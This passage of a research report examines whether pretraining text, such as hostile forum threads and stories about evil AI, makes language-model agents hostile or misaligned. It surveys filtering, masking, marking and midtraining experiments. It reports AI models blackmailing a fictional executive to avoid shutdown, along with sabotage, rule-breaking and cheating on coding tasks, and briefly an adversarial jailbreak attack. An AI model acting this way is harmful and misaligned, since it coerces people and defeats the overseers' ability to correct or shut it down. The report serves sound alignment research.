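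Comparing the retrained model with the original is not enough either. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued training four finished chat models on posts from Twitter (now X). Their "junk" posts were short and very popular, and their control posts were long and had no likes, replies or retweets. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then received the same brief instruction training. A multiple-choice personality questionnaire gave these scores, out of 100, for Llama 3 8B:

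| Trait | Original model | After junk posts | After control posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 75.7 | 39.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 47.0 | 21.9 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 64.3 | 75.3 |

Training on junk posts raised the model's psychopathy score by 73.5 points, but training on the control posts, which were unpopular and long, raised it by about half as much. The control posts lowered the narcissism score, so without them the effect of junk would be overstated for psychopathy and understated for narcissism. The result also depends on how junk is defined. When GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by content rather than by popularity and length, junk posts left the model slightly less narcissistic than control posts did (20.9 against 24.2).

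The corpora should contain the same number of tokens and repeat documents equally often. Each corpus needs several training runs, preferably with the same random seeds used for every corpus, so that the researcher can compare the runs in pairs.

Post-training must also be identical, or a difference between the finished agents could come from either pretraining or post-training. Tice and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect that their pretraining data had on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. A difference between base models may therefore shrink or disappear after post-training, so the finished agents need to be tested too.

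Finally, the test should not depend on the classifier that selected the text. A classifier that mainly detects swearing will remove swearing from the corpus, and will then give a low toxicity score to a model that swears less but expresses just as many grievances.

### Why two genres need four models

Suppose that hostile issue threads and forum arguments each contain enough quarrels to teach a model to attack people who reject its work. Removing one genre then changes very little, because the model can learn the behavior from the other. These invented rates illustrate the problem:

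| Training data | Share of rejections that end in hostility (invented) |
|---|---|
| Both genres | 12% |
| Forum arguments only | 11% |
| Issue threads only | 11% |
| Neither genre | 4% |

A researcher who trained only the first three models would see a drop of one percentage point for each genre, and might conclude that the two together account for 2 of the 12 points. In fact they account for 8. Writing $A$ for the issue threads and $B$ for the forum arguments, the overlap between them is

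$$\bigl[H(D) - H(D \setminus (A \cup B))\bigr] - \bigl[H(D) - H(D \setminus A)\bigr] - \bigl[H(D) - H(D \setminus B)\bigr] = 8 - 1 - 1 = 6$$

points. A positive number means that one genre can stand in for the other. A negative number means that they cause hostility mainly in combination.

The effect of removing both genres is also much easier to detect. By the formulas given earlier, telling 12% from 11% takes about 16,000 test runs of each model. If the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, it also takes about 140 training runs per corpus. Telling 12% from 4% takes about 180 test runs of each model and two or three training runs per corpus, though I would still want four or five because the training-run formula assumes the standard deviation is known. It makes sense to compare the models with both genres and with neither before training the other two.

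The number of combinations doubles with each additional genre, so testing every combination of five genres would require 32 models. A smaller experiment would train seven models, one with all five genres, one with none, and one with each genre alone. This would show whether any single genre is enough to cause hostility, but not how pairs of genres combine.

An imperfect filter can hide an effect in the same way. If a filter misses a fifth of the hostile threads, and that fifth is enough to teach the behavior, removing the rest will seem to have done nothing.

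### Toxicity filtering in 2023

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, in what was then the largest published set of such experiments. For some models, they filtered C4, a cleaned web crawl, with the Perspective API, which scores text for insults, threats and profanity. The most lenient filter kept 98% of the data and the strictest kept 61%.

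Stricter filtering made the models write less toxic text, but it made them somewhat worse at answering questions and worse at recognizing toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. When the researchers removed the least toxic documents instead, the resulting model recognized toxicity best on every dataset. Filtering for quality, by keeping text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, increased toxic output.

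They also removed one whole source at a time from the Pile, an open corpus with labeled parts. The changes below are in the average toxicity score of the models' output, relative to a model trained on the full corpus.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 6.9% | −5.2 |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 26.9% | −2.1 |
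| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 |
| Code | 19.1% | +0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 |

The "Social" row is the closest of these to a test of forum text. It shows almost no effect on average, but the results for toxic and harmless prompts moved in opposite directions. Without the social text, the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic completion fell from 88.9% to 85.4%, while the share of harmless prompts that did so rose from 45.4% to 47.2%. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so both changes could be due to chance. The model could also still learn to quarrel from the rest of the Pile.

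Removing books reduced toxic output the most. This fits what the score measures, because books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source. It also suggests that a model's bad language doesn't have to come from the internet. The score wasn't designed to detect grievances, so the result is weak evidence about them. In addition, the filtering experiments used the Perspective API both to select the text and to score the output.

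Two experiments from 2025 challenge the conclusion developers drew from this work, that filtering forces a choice between a model that writes toxic text and one that can't recognize it. In one, adding toxic text made a model easier to detoxify later. In the other, models learned to recognize toxic text without learning to write it.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips.

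Their reasoning was geometric. When a model represents more features, such as toxicity or a topic, than its internal activity has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, then its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

the largest overlap between it and any other feature. Suppressing a heavily entangled feature disturbs whatever shares its direction. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. Li and colleagues expected the same of toxicity, which is rare in a clean corpus. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity did detect toxic text more accurately after training with 25% 4chan, by about one percentage point on average.

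They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which finds the direction associated with toxicity in 30 attention heads and pushes their activity away from it while the model writes. They had the models continue prompts from the benchmarks ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, whose sentence openings tend to draw toxic continuations. The Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

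| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
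| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The untreated 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, but every treatment reversed the order. On ToxiGen, the 4chan posts raised the base model's score by 8 points but lowered the preference-trained model's score by 11. In the earlier notation, the sign of $H(D,T) - H(D \setminus G,T)$ can depend on the later training $T$, so researchers who experiment on base models could blame a genre that makes the finished agent less hostile.

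Steering worked best on the model whose training data was 10% 4chan. Steered models trained with a higher share of 4chan were more toxic than that one, but still less toxic than the steered clean model.

The comparison looks less favorable once we account for how much steering worsens the models' predictions of ordinary text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on web text from 2.62 to 3.23, but the clean model's only from 2.60 to 2.88. A fairer comparison uses treatments that leave the models with about the same loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). The 4chan model then does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

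Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, adding text optimized to make them comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of forum text. The researchers held the amount of clean text constant, so adding 4chan text raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens and the 4chan models trained for longer. No model received the same amount of harmless forum text, so some of the effect could come from informal writing in general. The models were also small and completed short passages without tools. Finally, 10% is a far larger share than that of toxic issue threads, which the earlier estimate put at about one token in 13,000,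 and nobody knows whether the reversal would happen at that level.

### Training on Reddit

The best-controlled Reddit experiment comes from a paper on a different question, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a copy of OLMo 1B saved four billion tokens before the end of pretraining. They replaced about 5% of the remaining text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's corpus.

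The researchers trained one set of models on all 212 million tokens of this Reddit text. They trained another set only on the sentences a classifier had rated harmless, to separate the effect of toxicity from that of Reddit's style. They also compared these models with the original OLMo 1B, which finished its training without any of these documents. For each mixture, they trained three models with different data orders and selections of Reddit text. They gave every model the same instruction training before testing it again. They used one classifier to choose the text and another to score the output.

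Before instruction training, the models trained on all the Reddit text produced significantly more toxic completions than any of the others. The models trained on only its harmless sentences did not, so the toxic sentences themselves had an effect. The amount of toxic text was also more realistic than Li and colleagues' 10%. Of the 212 million tokens, the classifier rated 34 million as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. The 34 million is close to the 38 million tokens of toxic issue threads that a 500-billion-token corpus might contain. But the Reddit text was concentrated in the last four billion tokens of training, where it may have had more influence than if it had been spread through a much longer run.

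Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence that models can learn hostility from forum text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used data from Reddit's Change My View forum, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They selected 24,000 pairs of posts and replies in which the reply was both persuasive and toxic, and trained the Qwen-2-7B base model to write the reply. The training replies averaged 0.362 on a harassment scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained five models this way, along with comparison models that learned from non-toxic replies.

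They mainly wanted to test inoculation prompting as a remedy. They added a request such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" to every training prompt, then left it out when testing the model. With four of the five requests they tried, the model's replies were less harassing than those of a model trained on the plain prompts and asked to be polite only at test time. Strongly worded requests worked better than mild ones. The model apparently learned to be nasty when asked, and carried less of that behavior over to ordinary prompts.

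This is far from showing that Reddit text in a pretraining corpus makes agents hostile. The researchers trained the model almost entirely on replies selected for toxicity, whereas a pretraining corpus also includes the forum's many civil replies. They trained it to write as the person replying, while pretraining teaches a model to predict everyone in a thread. The test used the same task as the training. The model also received no further training, but commercial models go through extensive post-training after pretraining.

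The remedy's success suggests a reason pretraining might have less effect. A forum thread usually has features that identify it as one, such as usernames, a page layout and an angry comment just above the hostile reply. If a model can attribute the hostility to those features, as it did to the added request, it may be hostile only in text that looks like a forum. An agent replying in an issue thread would still be at risk of hostility, since its prompt has many of the same features.

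### Deleting, masking or marking hostile text

A developer who found that hostile text did contribute to an agent's behavior would have alternatives to deleting it.

Wang and colleagues call theirs SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier labels each token as risky or safe, and the model trains on the loss

$$-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{safe}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{risky}} f(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

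The masked version sets $f = 0$. Coalson and colleagues made the same change to the loss when they set $\lambda = 0$, but they used influence scores to pick the tokens, while this method uses a classifier. The model still has to represent an insult well enough to predict a moderator's reply to it, but it is not trained to write insults. The other version sets $f = \log(1 - p)$, which penalizes the model for giving risky tokens a high probability.

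Both versions recognized toxic comments better and wrote less toxic text than models trained normally on the same Reddit text. They still had the best balance of the two abilities after instruction training. However, the penalty apparently also discouraged some of Reddit's ordinary style, since the penalized models had a perplexity of 17.9 on harmless Reddit text, compared with 17.1 for the masked ones.

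Marking keeps the hostile text in the training data but ties it to a signal that will be absent when people use the model. Lee, Han and Yun did this with hazardous biology in *Mark, Don't Erase* (July 2026). They continued pretraining existing models with a special token before each hazardous sentence, then fine-tuned each model to give the hazardous answer when the token was present and to refuse when it was absent. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered accuracy on hazardous questions to 1.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on general knowledge to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions.

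Most of the benefit seems to come from the fine-tuning. On a scale that combines safety and usefulness, where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.831 with the marked sentences and 0.701 with the token in the fine-tuning data alone. Lee and colleagues did not mark a corpus from the start of pretraining. They also assume the company running the model controls the token, but anyone who downloaded the weights could add it.

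*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a similar attempt to contain misbehavior itself. The researchers added 300 million tokens of synthetic documents to the midtraining of a model with 120 billion parameters. The documents described AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with prompts that placed it in that mode. Outside the mode, a version trained on documents covering several kinds of misbehavior gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the documents. Its rate of broader misalignment was 17%, compared with 41%. But prompts that merely resembled the special mode brought some of the misbehavior back, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.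 Asking for bad advice in the training prompts, much as Wichers and colleagues asked for meanness, worked at least as well.

Developers can also mark text by its source, so they don't need to decide which text is hostile. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on web pages together with their addresses. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made these models' output less toxic, and the effect was larger than in a normally trained model. Developers could mark text from issue trackers and forums the same way.

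| Remedy | What the model learns | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Little about hostile text | Classifying documents, then pretraining again | The model may fail to recognize hostility, and may learn it from other genres |
| Masking (SLUNG) | To read hostile text but not to write it | Classifying every token, then training on the text with the new loss | A toxicity classifier would leave most of a polite grievance unmasked |
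| Marking | To write hostile text only after the token | Labeling sentences, further pretraining and matching fine-tuning | The behavior can leak, and anyone with the weights can use the token |

One argument against deletion is that an agent working in public projects needs to recognize hostility, if only to avoid answering it in kind. I think masking is the most promising of the three. It also makes for a cleaner experiment, because both models can read the same documents and no replacement text is needed. But masking has a serious weakness with grievances. The matplotlib post contained almost no abusive words, so a developer would have to mask the whole argument.

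### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes GitHub issues, Stack Exchange or Reddit from a pretraining corpus and then measures how an agent treats people. Longpre and colleagues removed social text and Wang and colleagues added Reddit text, but both groups measured toxic completions. Such an experiment is feasible, and existing work gives enough detail to design it.

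The experiment needs four corpora: one with both hostile issue threads and hostile forum arguments, one with only the threads, one with only the arguments, and one with neither. A classifier that detects grievances as well as insults should select the hostile text. In place of each omitted issue thread, a corpus should include a civil one of about the same length from the same project, in which a maintainer also refuses a contribution. In place of each omitted forum argument, it should include a civil one from the same forum. All four models would then learn what a rejection looks like, and their training data would differ only in how people respond to it.

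The hostile issue threads should make up about one token in 13,000, as in an ordinary corpus, and ten times that share in extra versions of the corpus. There may not be enough real text for the higher share. The training data for Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, includes about 10 billion tokens of issues and pull requests before repetition. At the rate of toxicity measured on GitHub, these would contain about 77 million tokens of toxic threads. A 500-billion-token corpus would need about 380 million at the higher share, so each thread would have to appear about five times, and so would its civil replacement.

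The models should have about seven billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained billion-parameter models, which scored 31% to 33% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Those models would probably be too weak to run an agent's tools. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 chip-hours for each base model, so training 12 models, with three seeds for each of four corpora, would take 240,000 chip-hours.

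A version that uses less compute would train one model without either genre for the first nine tenths of training, then finish training twelve copies of it on the four corpora. This would take about 42,000 chip-hours. It would test only late exposure to the hostile text, so a negative result would leave open whether earlier exposure matters.

All the models should receive the same example conversations and preference training, including some practice using tools. Reinforcement learning can wait for a follow-up, since each model would generate its own training data during that stage. The researchers should also keep the base models, in case post-training reverses the effect as it did with 4chan text.

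Researchers could test each agent with the simulated rejection and scoring guide described earlier, using 50 invented scenarios and 15 runs of each. Graders should not know which corpus a model trained on. In some scenarios the rejection should arrive by email, and in others as an error code from an automated checker. A separate test should measure how well each model recognizes hostile comments.

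The main comparison, fixed in advance, should be between agents trained with both genres and agents trained with neither. If the rate of hostility varies by 3 points between training runs, three seeds per corpus are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would take 16 seeds per corpus.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The genres raise hostility only in issue threads and forums | The agent is probably continuing a familiar scene |
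| They also raise hostility in email | They probably supply a persona |
| They raise hostility only at ten times the ordinary dose | Such text can teach hostility, but an ordinary corpus may contain too little of it |
| They make base models more hostile but finished agents less so | Deleting the text would make the agents worse |
| They make no difference at either dose | The hostility probably comes from other text or from later training |

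## Retraining with more or less text about AI systems

The main alternative to human quarrels as an explanation for hostile agents is text about AI. The web contains decades of stories, news articles and essays in which AI systems deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. The hypothesis that models act out such text is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Researchers have tested it more directly than the hypothesis about forum text, by pretraining a model without most of the text about AI. Anthropic has also publicly said that such text was the original source of its models' blackmail attempts.

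### Pretraining with and without text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model that were trained on different text about AI. The first was trained on the ordinary amount. For the second, the researchers replaced every document that a blocklist flagged, 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Two more were trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

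Each of the test's 4,174 questions puts an AI in a difficult situation and offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents retell the situations in the article questions in forms such as news reports, research papers and film summaries, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. No documents cover the textbook questions, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations.

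The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. After post-training, the prompt described the models as helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Finished model, article questions | Finished model, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
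| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Removing text about AI prevented about a third of the base model's bad choices on the article questions and nearly half on the textbook questions.

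Adding bad examples throughout training had less effect than the hypothesis suggests. The researchers added about 5.5 billion tokens written for the purpose, but the base model's rate rose by only 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, this model behaved better than both the unfiltered model (21% against 34%) and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues compare this with the 4chan experiment, in which toxic pretraining data made a model easier to detoxify later.

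The same kind of document had a much larger effect when added after midtraining. A tenth as much raised the base model's rate to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions. After post-training, these models were still worse than the unfiltered one, by 9 and 7 points. They are also fairer to compare with the unfiltered model, because they started from the same pretrained checkpoint. The model with bad examples throughout came from a separate pretraining run, with the data in a different order.

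Nobody has explained why bad examples spread throughout training led to a better finished model while bad examples added late led to a worse one. In the run with bad examples throughout, the rate of bad choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad examples had not changed. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so this could be a quirk of one run. Their reported error margins, mostly 1 or 2 points, measure variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs.

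Adding good examples had the largest and most lasting effect. The base model's rate on the article questions was 9% when the researchers added them to the full corpus and 4% when they added them to the filtered one, but most of that difference disappeared after post-training. A developer who adds good examples may therefore gain little by also deleting the bad ones.

### What the filter removed

Of these experiments, the filtering experiment comes closest to testing the counterfactual in this report's definition of tracing. It shows that something in the flagged 9% of the corpus made bad choices more common. The blocklist also removed a lot of text other than stories about evil AI, so the result doesn't establish that those stories were the cause.

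The filter removed any document that contained certain terms, including "HAL 9000", "Skynet", "OpenAI", "LLM" and "transformer", which is also a word for electrical equipment. It also removed documents that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from a list of negative terms, which included "kills" and "evil" but also "goals" and "consciousness". Many of the terms that triggered the filter most often came from technical machine learning. The removed documents that Tice and colleagues print include a report on a public meeting about military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a course on networking.

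The researchers made the filter this broad because they wanted it to catch all 230 documents they had labeled as showing AI or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people, while still flagging less than 10% of the corpus. The filtered model is therefore a good test of what happens when a model knows little about AI. Testing the effect of hostile portrayals in particular would require a third corpus that replaces them with neutral text about AI.

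The filtered model's results are evidence against the simpler worry that it was just confused by questions about AI. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, and the filtered model's rates are further from 50% than the unfiltered model's. The unfiltered model may have been the more confused of the two, since it had the strongest tendency to choose an option for its position. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. A preference for one position could therefore explain part of the unfiltered model's 45%, but hardly all of it. The model would have to choose the same position about 87% of the time to produce the whole gap on the article questions, and most of the prompts for the base models gave rates between 40% and 60%.

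The larger problem is that answering these questions is very different from acting as an agent. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when answering as a harmless assistant and 99% of the time when the researchers told it to answer as a misaligned AI. A capable model can therefore easily identify the right answers. A small model needs only a simple rule, such as "the AI in these stories takes the cautious option", to score well on all 4,174 questions, and that rule may not affect what it writes to a maintainer.

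The documents that worked best were also the most similar to the test. Tice and colleagues tried two other sets of positive text, both fiction. One consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. It did much worse than the scenario documents, even though it had about 880 million tokens and they had 500 million. The researchers suggest that most of a novel's text is plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't apply a lesson from such a story to a dispute over its own shutdown.

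### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's evidence comes from larger models that used tools. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, May 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test with a fictional scenario. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a version in which the model monitors email at an invented company and learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

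The scenario gives the agent a motive, a secret and a way to use it, so these rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents blackmail anyone. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked what had caused the behavior. They considered three explanations:

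- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such conduct.
- Other training, such as reinforcement learning on coding, had generalized badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The blackmail scenario looked quite different, and they think Claude continued it as if it were the opening of a dramatic story.

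One test used a related scenario, in which the model can sabotage cancer research, and changed the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, though the rate under Claude was still quite high. We would expect this if safety training had attached good conduct to a character called Claude and left other AI characters as pretraining had made them.

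The researchers then tried to change those expectations directly. They trained a base model on synthetic stories about AI systems that behave well, followed by a small set of ordinary chats. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, which were not about blackmail, significantly reduced misbehavior across the tests. A larger dataset, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

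These stories worked, unlike the rewritten novels. The models were more capable this time, and the stories also differed from the novels in explaining why the AI acts as it does. Many show it handling criticism, setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which of these features matter, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

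Finally, the researchers tested whether the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. They trained four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already trained on constitution documents, in environments that target harmlessness. The versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned. Alignment improved even in the version without the documents, so they concluded that post-training was not the source of the problem.

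That last step is weaker than it looks, because reinforcement learning on harmlessness can only show that harmlessness training doesn't encourage blackmail. The second explanation blames reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics. Anthropic's public summary has a similar limitation, since the experiment it describes used a scaled-down version of post-training that focused on alignment data. The gap in safety training is well documented, but the experiments don't show how much of the resulting behavior came from pretraining and how much from training for capability.

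### From remedy to cause

Anthropic made a more specific claim when it announced this research. According to Euronews (2026), the company said it believed that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web added details such as "Reddit threads about Skynet", and its headline omitted the word "believe".

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the research for general readers, concludes that the behavior came from the pretrained model and that post-training failed to discourage it enough. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they do not test this claim. None of their experiments removed any text from pretraining.

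What they measured was the effect of adding good text. Write $P$ for the constitution documents and stories, $G$ for the text that portrays AI as evil, and $H$ for the rate of blackmail. The experiment found that

$$H(D) - H(D \cup P) = 65\% - 19\% = 46 \text{ points},$$

while the public statement concerns $H(D) - H(D \setminus G)$, which nobody measured. The first number puts no limit on the second. Suppose that a model pretrained without any evil AI would blackmail Johnson 10% of the time. Then Anthropic's statement is largely right. If the rate would instead be 60%, the statement is mostly wrong. Both are compatible with a fall to 19% after training on good examples.

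*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay on LessWrong, makes this objection ("hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about). In the comments, its author offers two other explanations of the same results. Claude might have learned blackmail from stories about people and cast itself as an employee about to lose a job. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power, and blackmail was the available way to pursue it. In either case, training on many stories about admirable AI could have outweighed the cause of the blackmail, even if that cause had nothing to do with stories about AI.

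Many other remedies also worked, which makes it harder to infer a cause from any one of them. Kutasov and colleagues trained on three million tokens of "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior across three scenarios from 22% to about 3%. Tens of millions of tokens in which an AI declines a similar temptation and explains why had a similar effect, whereas examples that showed the right action with less reasoning about ethics only lowered the rate to 15%. Adding descriptions of unused tools to the chat environments helped too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehavior with documents that discuss a model's rules. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026)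 reports broad improvements in alignment from rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The success of tool descriptions and ethical advice doesn't show that Claude resorted to blackmail because its training data contained too little of them, and the same caution applies to remedies that change the amount of text about AI.

The best reply to the objection comes from a commenter on the essay, who argues that the cause of the blackmail and its cure are separate questions. The success of ethical advice is weak evidence of where the blackmail came from. The success of the stories is stronger evidence, because they contained no blackmail, changed only what the model had learned about AI characters, and still had an effect after further training. This shows that a model's expectations about AI characters can influence its behavior in the scenario. It is therefore reasonable to suspect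 that the model's original expectations also influenced its behavior, and that they came from the text about AI in its corpus.

Other evidence supports this reply. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the training data, bad choices became less common. Models from five companies resorted to blackmail at high rates, and those companies probably have more in common in their web text than in their post-training, though the models also all faced the same contrived scenario, which may matter as much. Anthropic also worded its claim as a belief, writing "we believe".

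The reply makes a good case that pretraining contributed, but a weaker case that the cause was text about AI rather than text about people. The name test can't separate the two, because the model was an AI character under every name. It could have been continuing a story about a cornered machine or one about a cornered employee. A researcher could test this by giving a base model the same emails and varying whether the character reading them is an AI facing shutdown or a clerk facing dismissal. If the clerk blackmails Johnson as often as the AI does, the result can be explained without stories about evil AI.

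### Bad examples that reduced blackmail

In March 2026, two months before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI tested how stories about bad AI affect the blackmail rate. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the experiment, which used a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model far more capable than the ones Tice and colleagues trained. The researchers gave one copy 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' bad examples, another the same amount of good examples, and a third neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

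On the two-option questions, the results were in the expected order, with smaller differences than before. On the blackmail test, the model trained with good examples behaved best, but the model trained with bad examples also behaved substantially better than the one trained with neither. If stories about evil AI caused models to blackmail people, adding hundreds of millions of tokens of those stories should have made the model behave worse.

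OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model, however the AI in them behaved. A story about an AI that hides a security flaw also conveys that hiding it is wrong and that people look for such behavior. The model may also have become better at recognizing tests, which the researchers did not measure. Because the third model had no extra training, some of the difference could come from extra training on documents of any kind. A copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have been a useful control.

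The result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim. OpenAI's documents discuss their scenarios explicitly, as a case study would, while a novel about a murderous computer may never describe the computer's behavior as unusual for a computer. Midtraining on a finished corpus also differs from removing text at the start. But this is the only experiment here that varied text about bad AI and then measured blackmail, and the effect was the opposite of what Anthropic's claim implies.

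It also gives some support to the explanation that Anthropic tested least. During reinforcement learning for capability, alignment improved on every one of OpenAI's chat tests except the one for blackmail. This is weak evidence at most, since the researchers don't say that blackmail became more common.

The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests of how they acted as agents, which covered secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model with good examples did best on some of these tests and worst on one. So in the only replication with a strong reasoning model, documents about AI changed answers to questions about AI much more clearly than they changed agents' actions.

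### How easily later examples override earlier text

OpenAI's result may reflect how much later training its models received. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how little later training is needed to produce such a result. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches lead to the same choice.

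When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had determined which approach it would follow, which the fine-tuning had left open. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones in which the clerk broke the charter to save money, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

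Another version used a smaller model and replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning. That model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The charter documents also only partly improved compliance with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, raising the large model's rate of following them from 19% to 53%.

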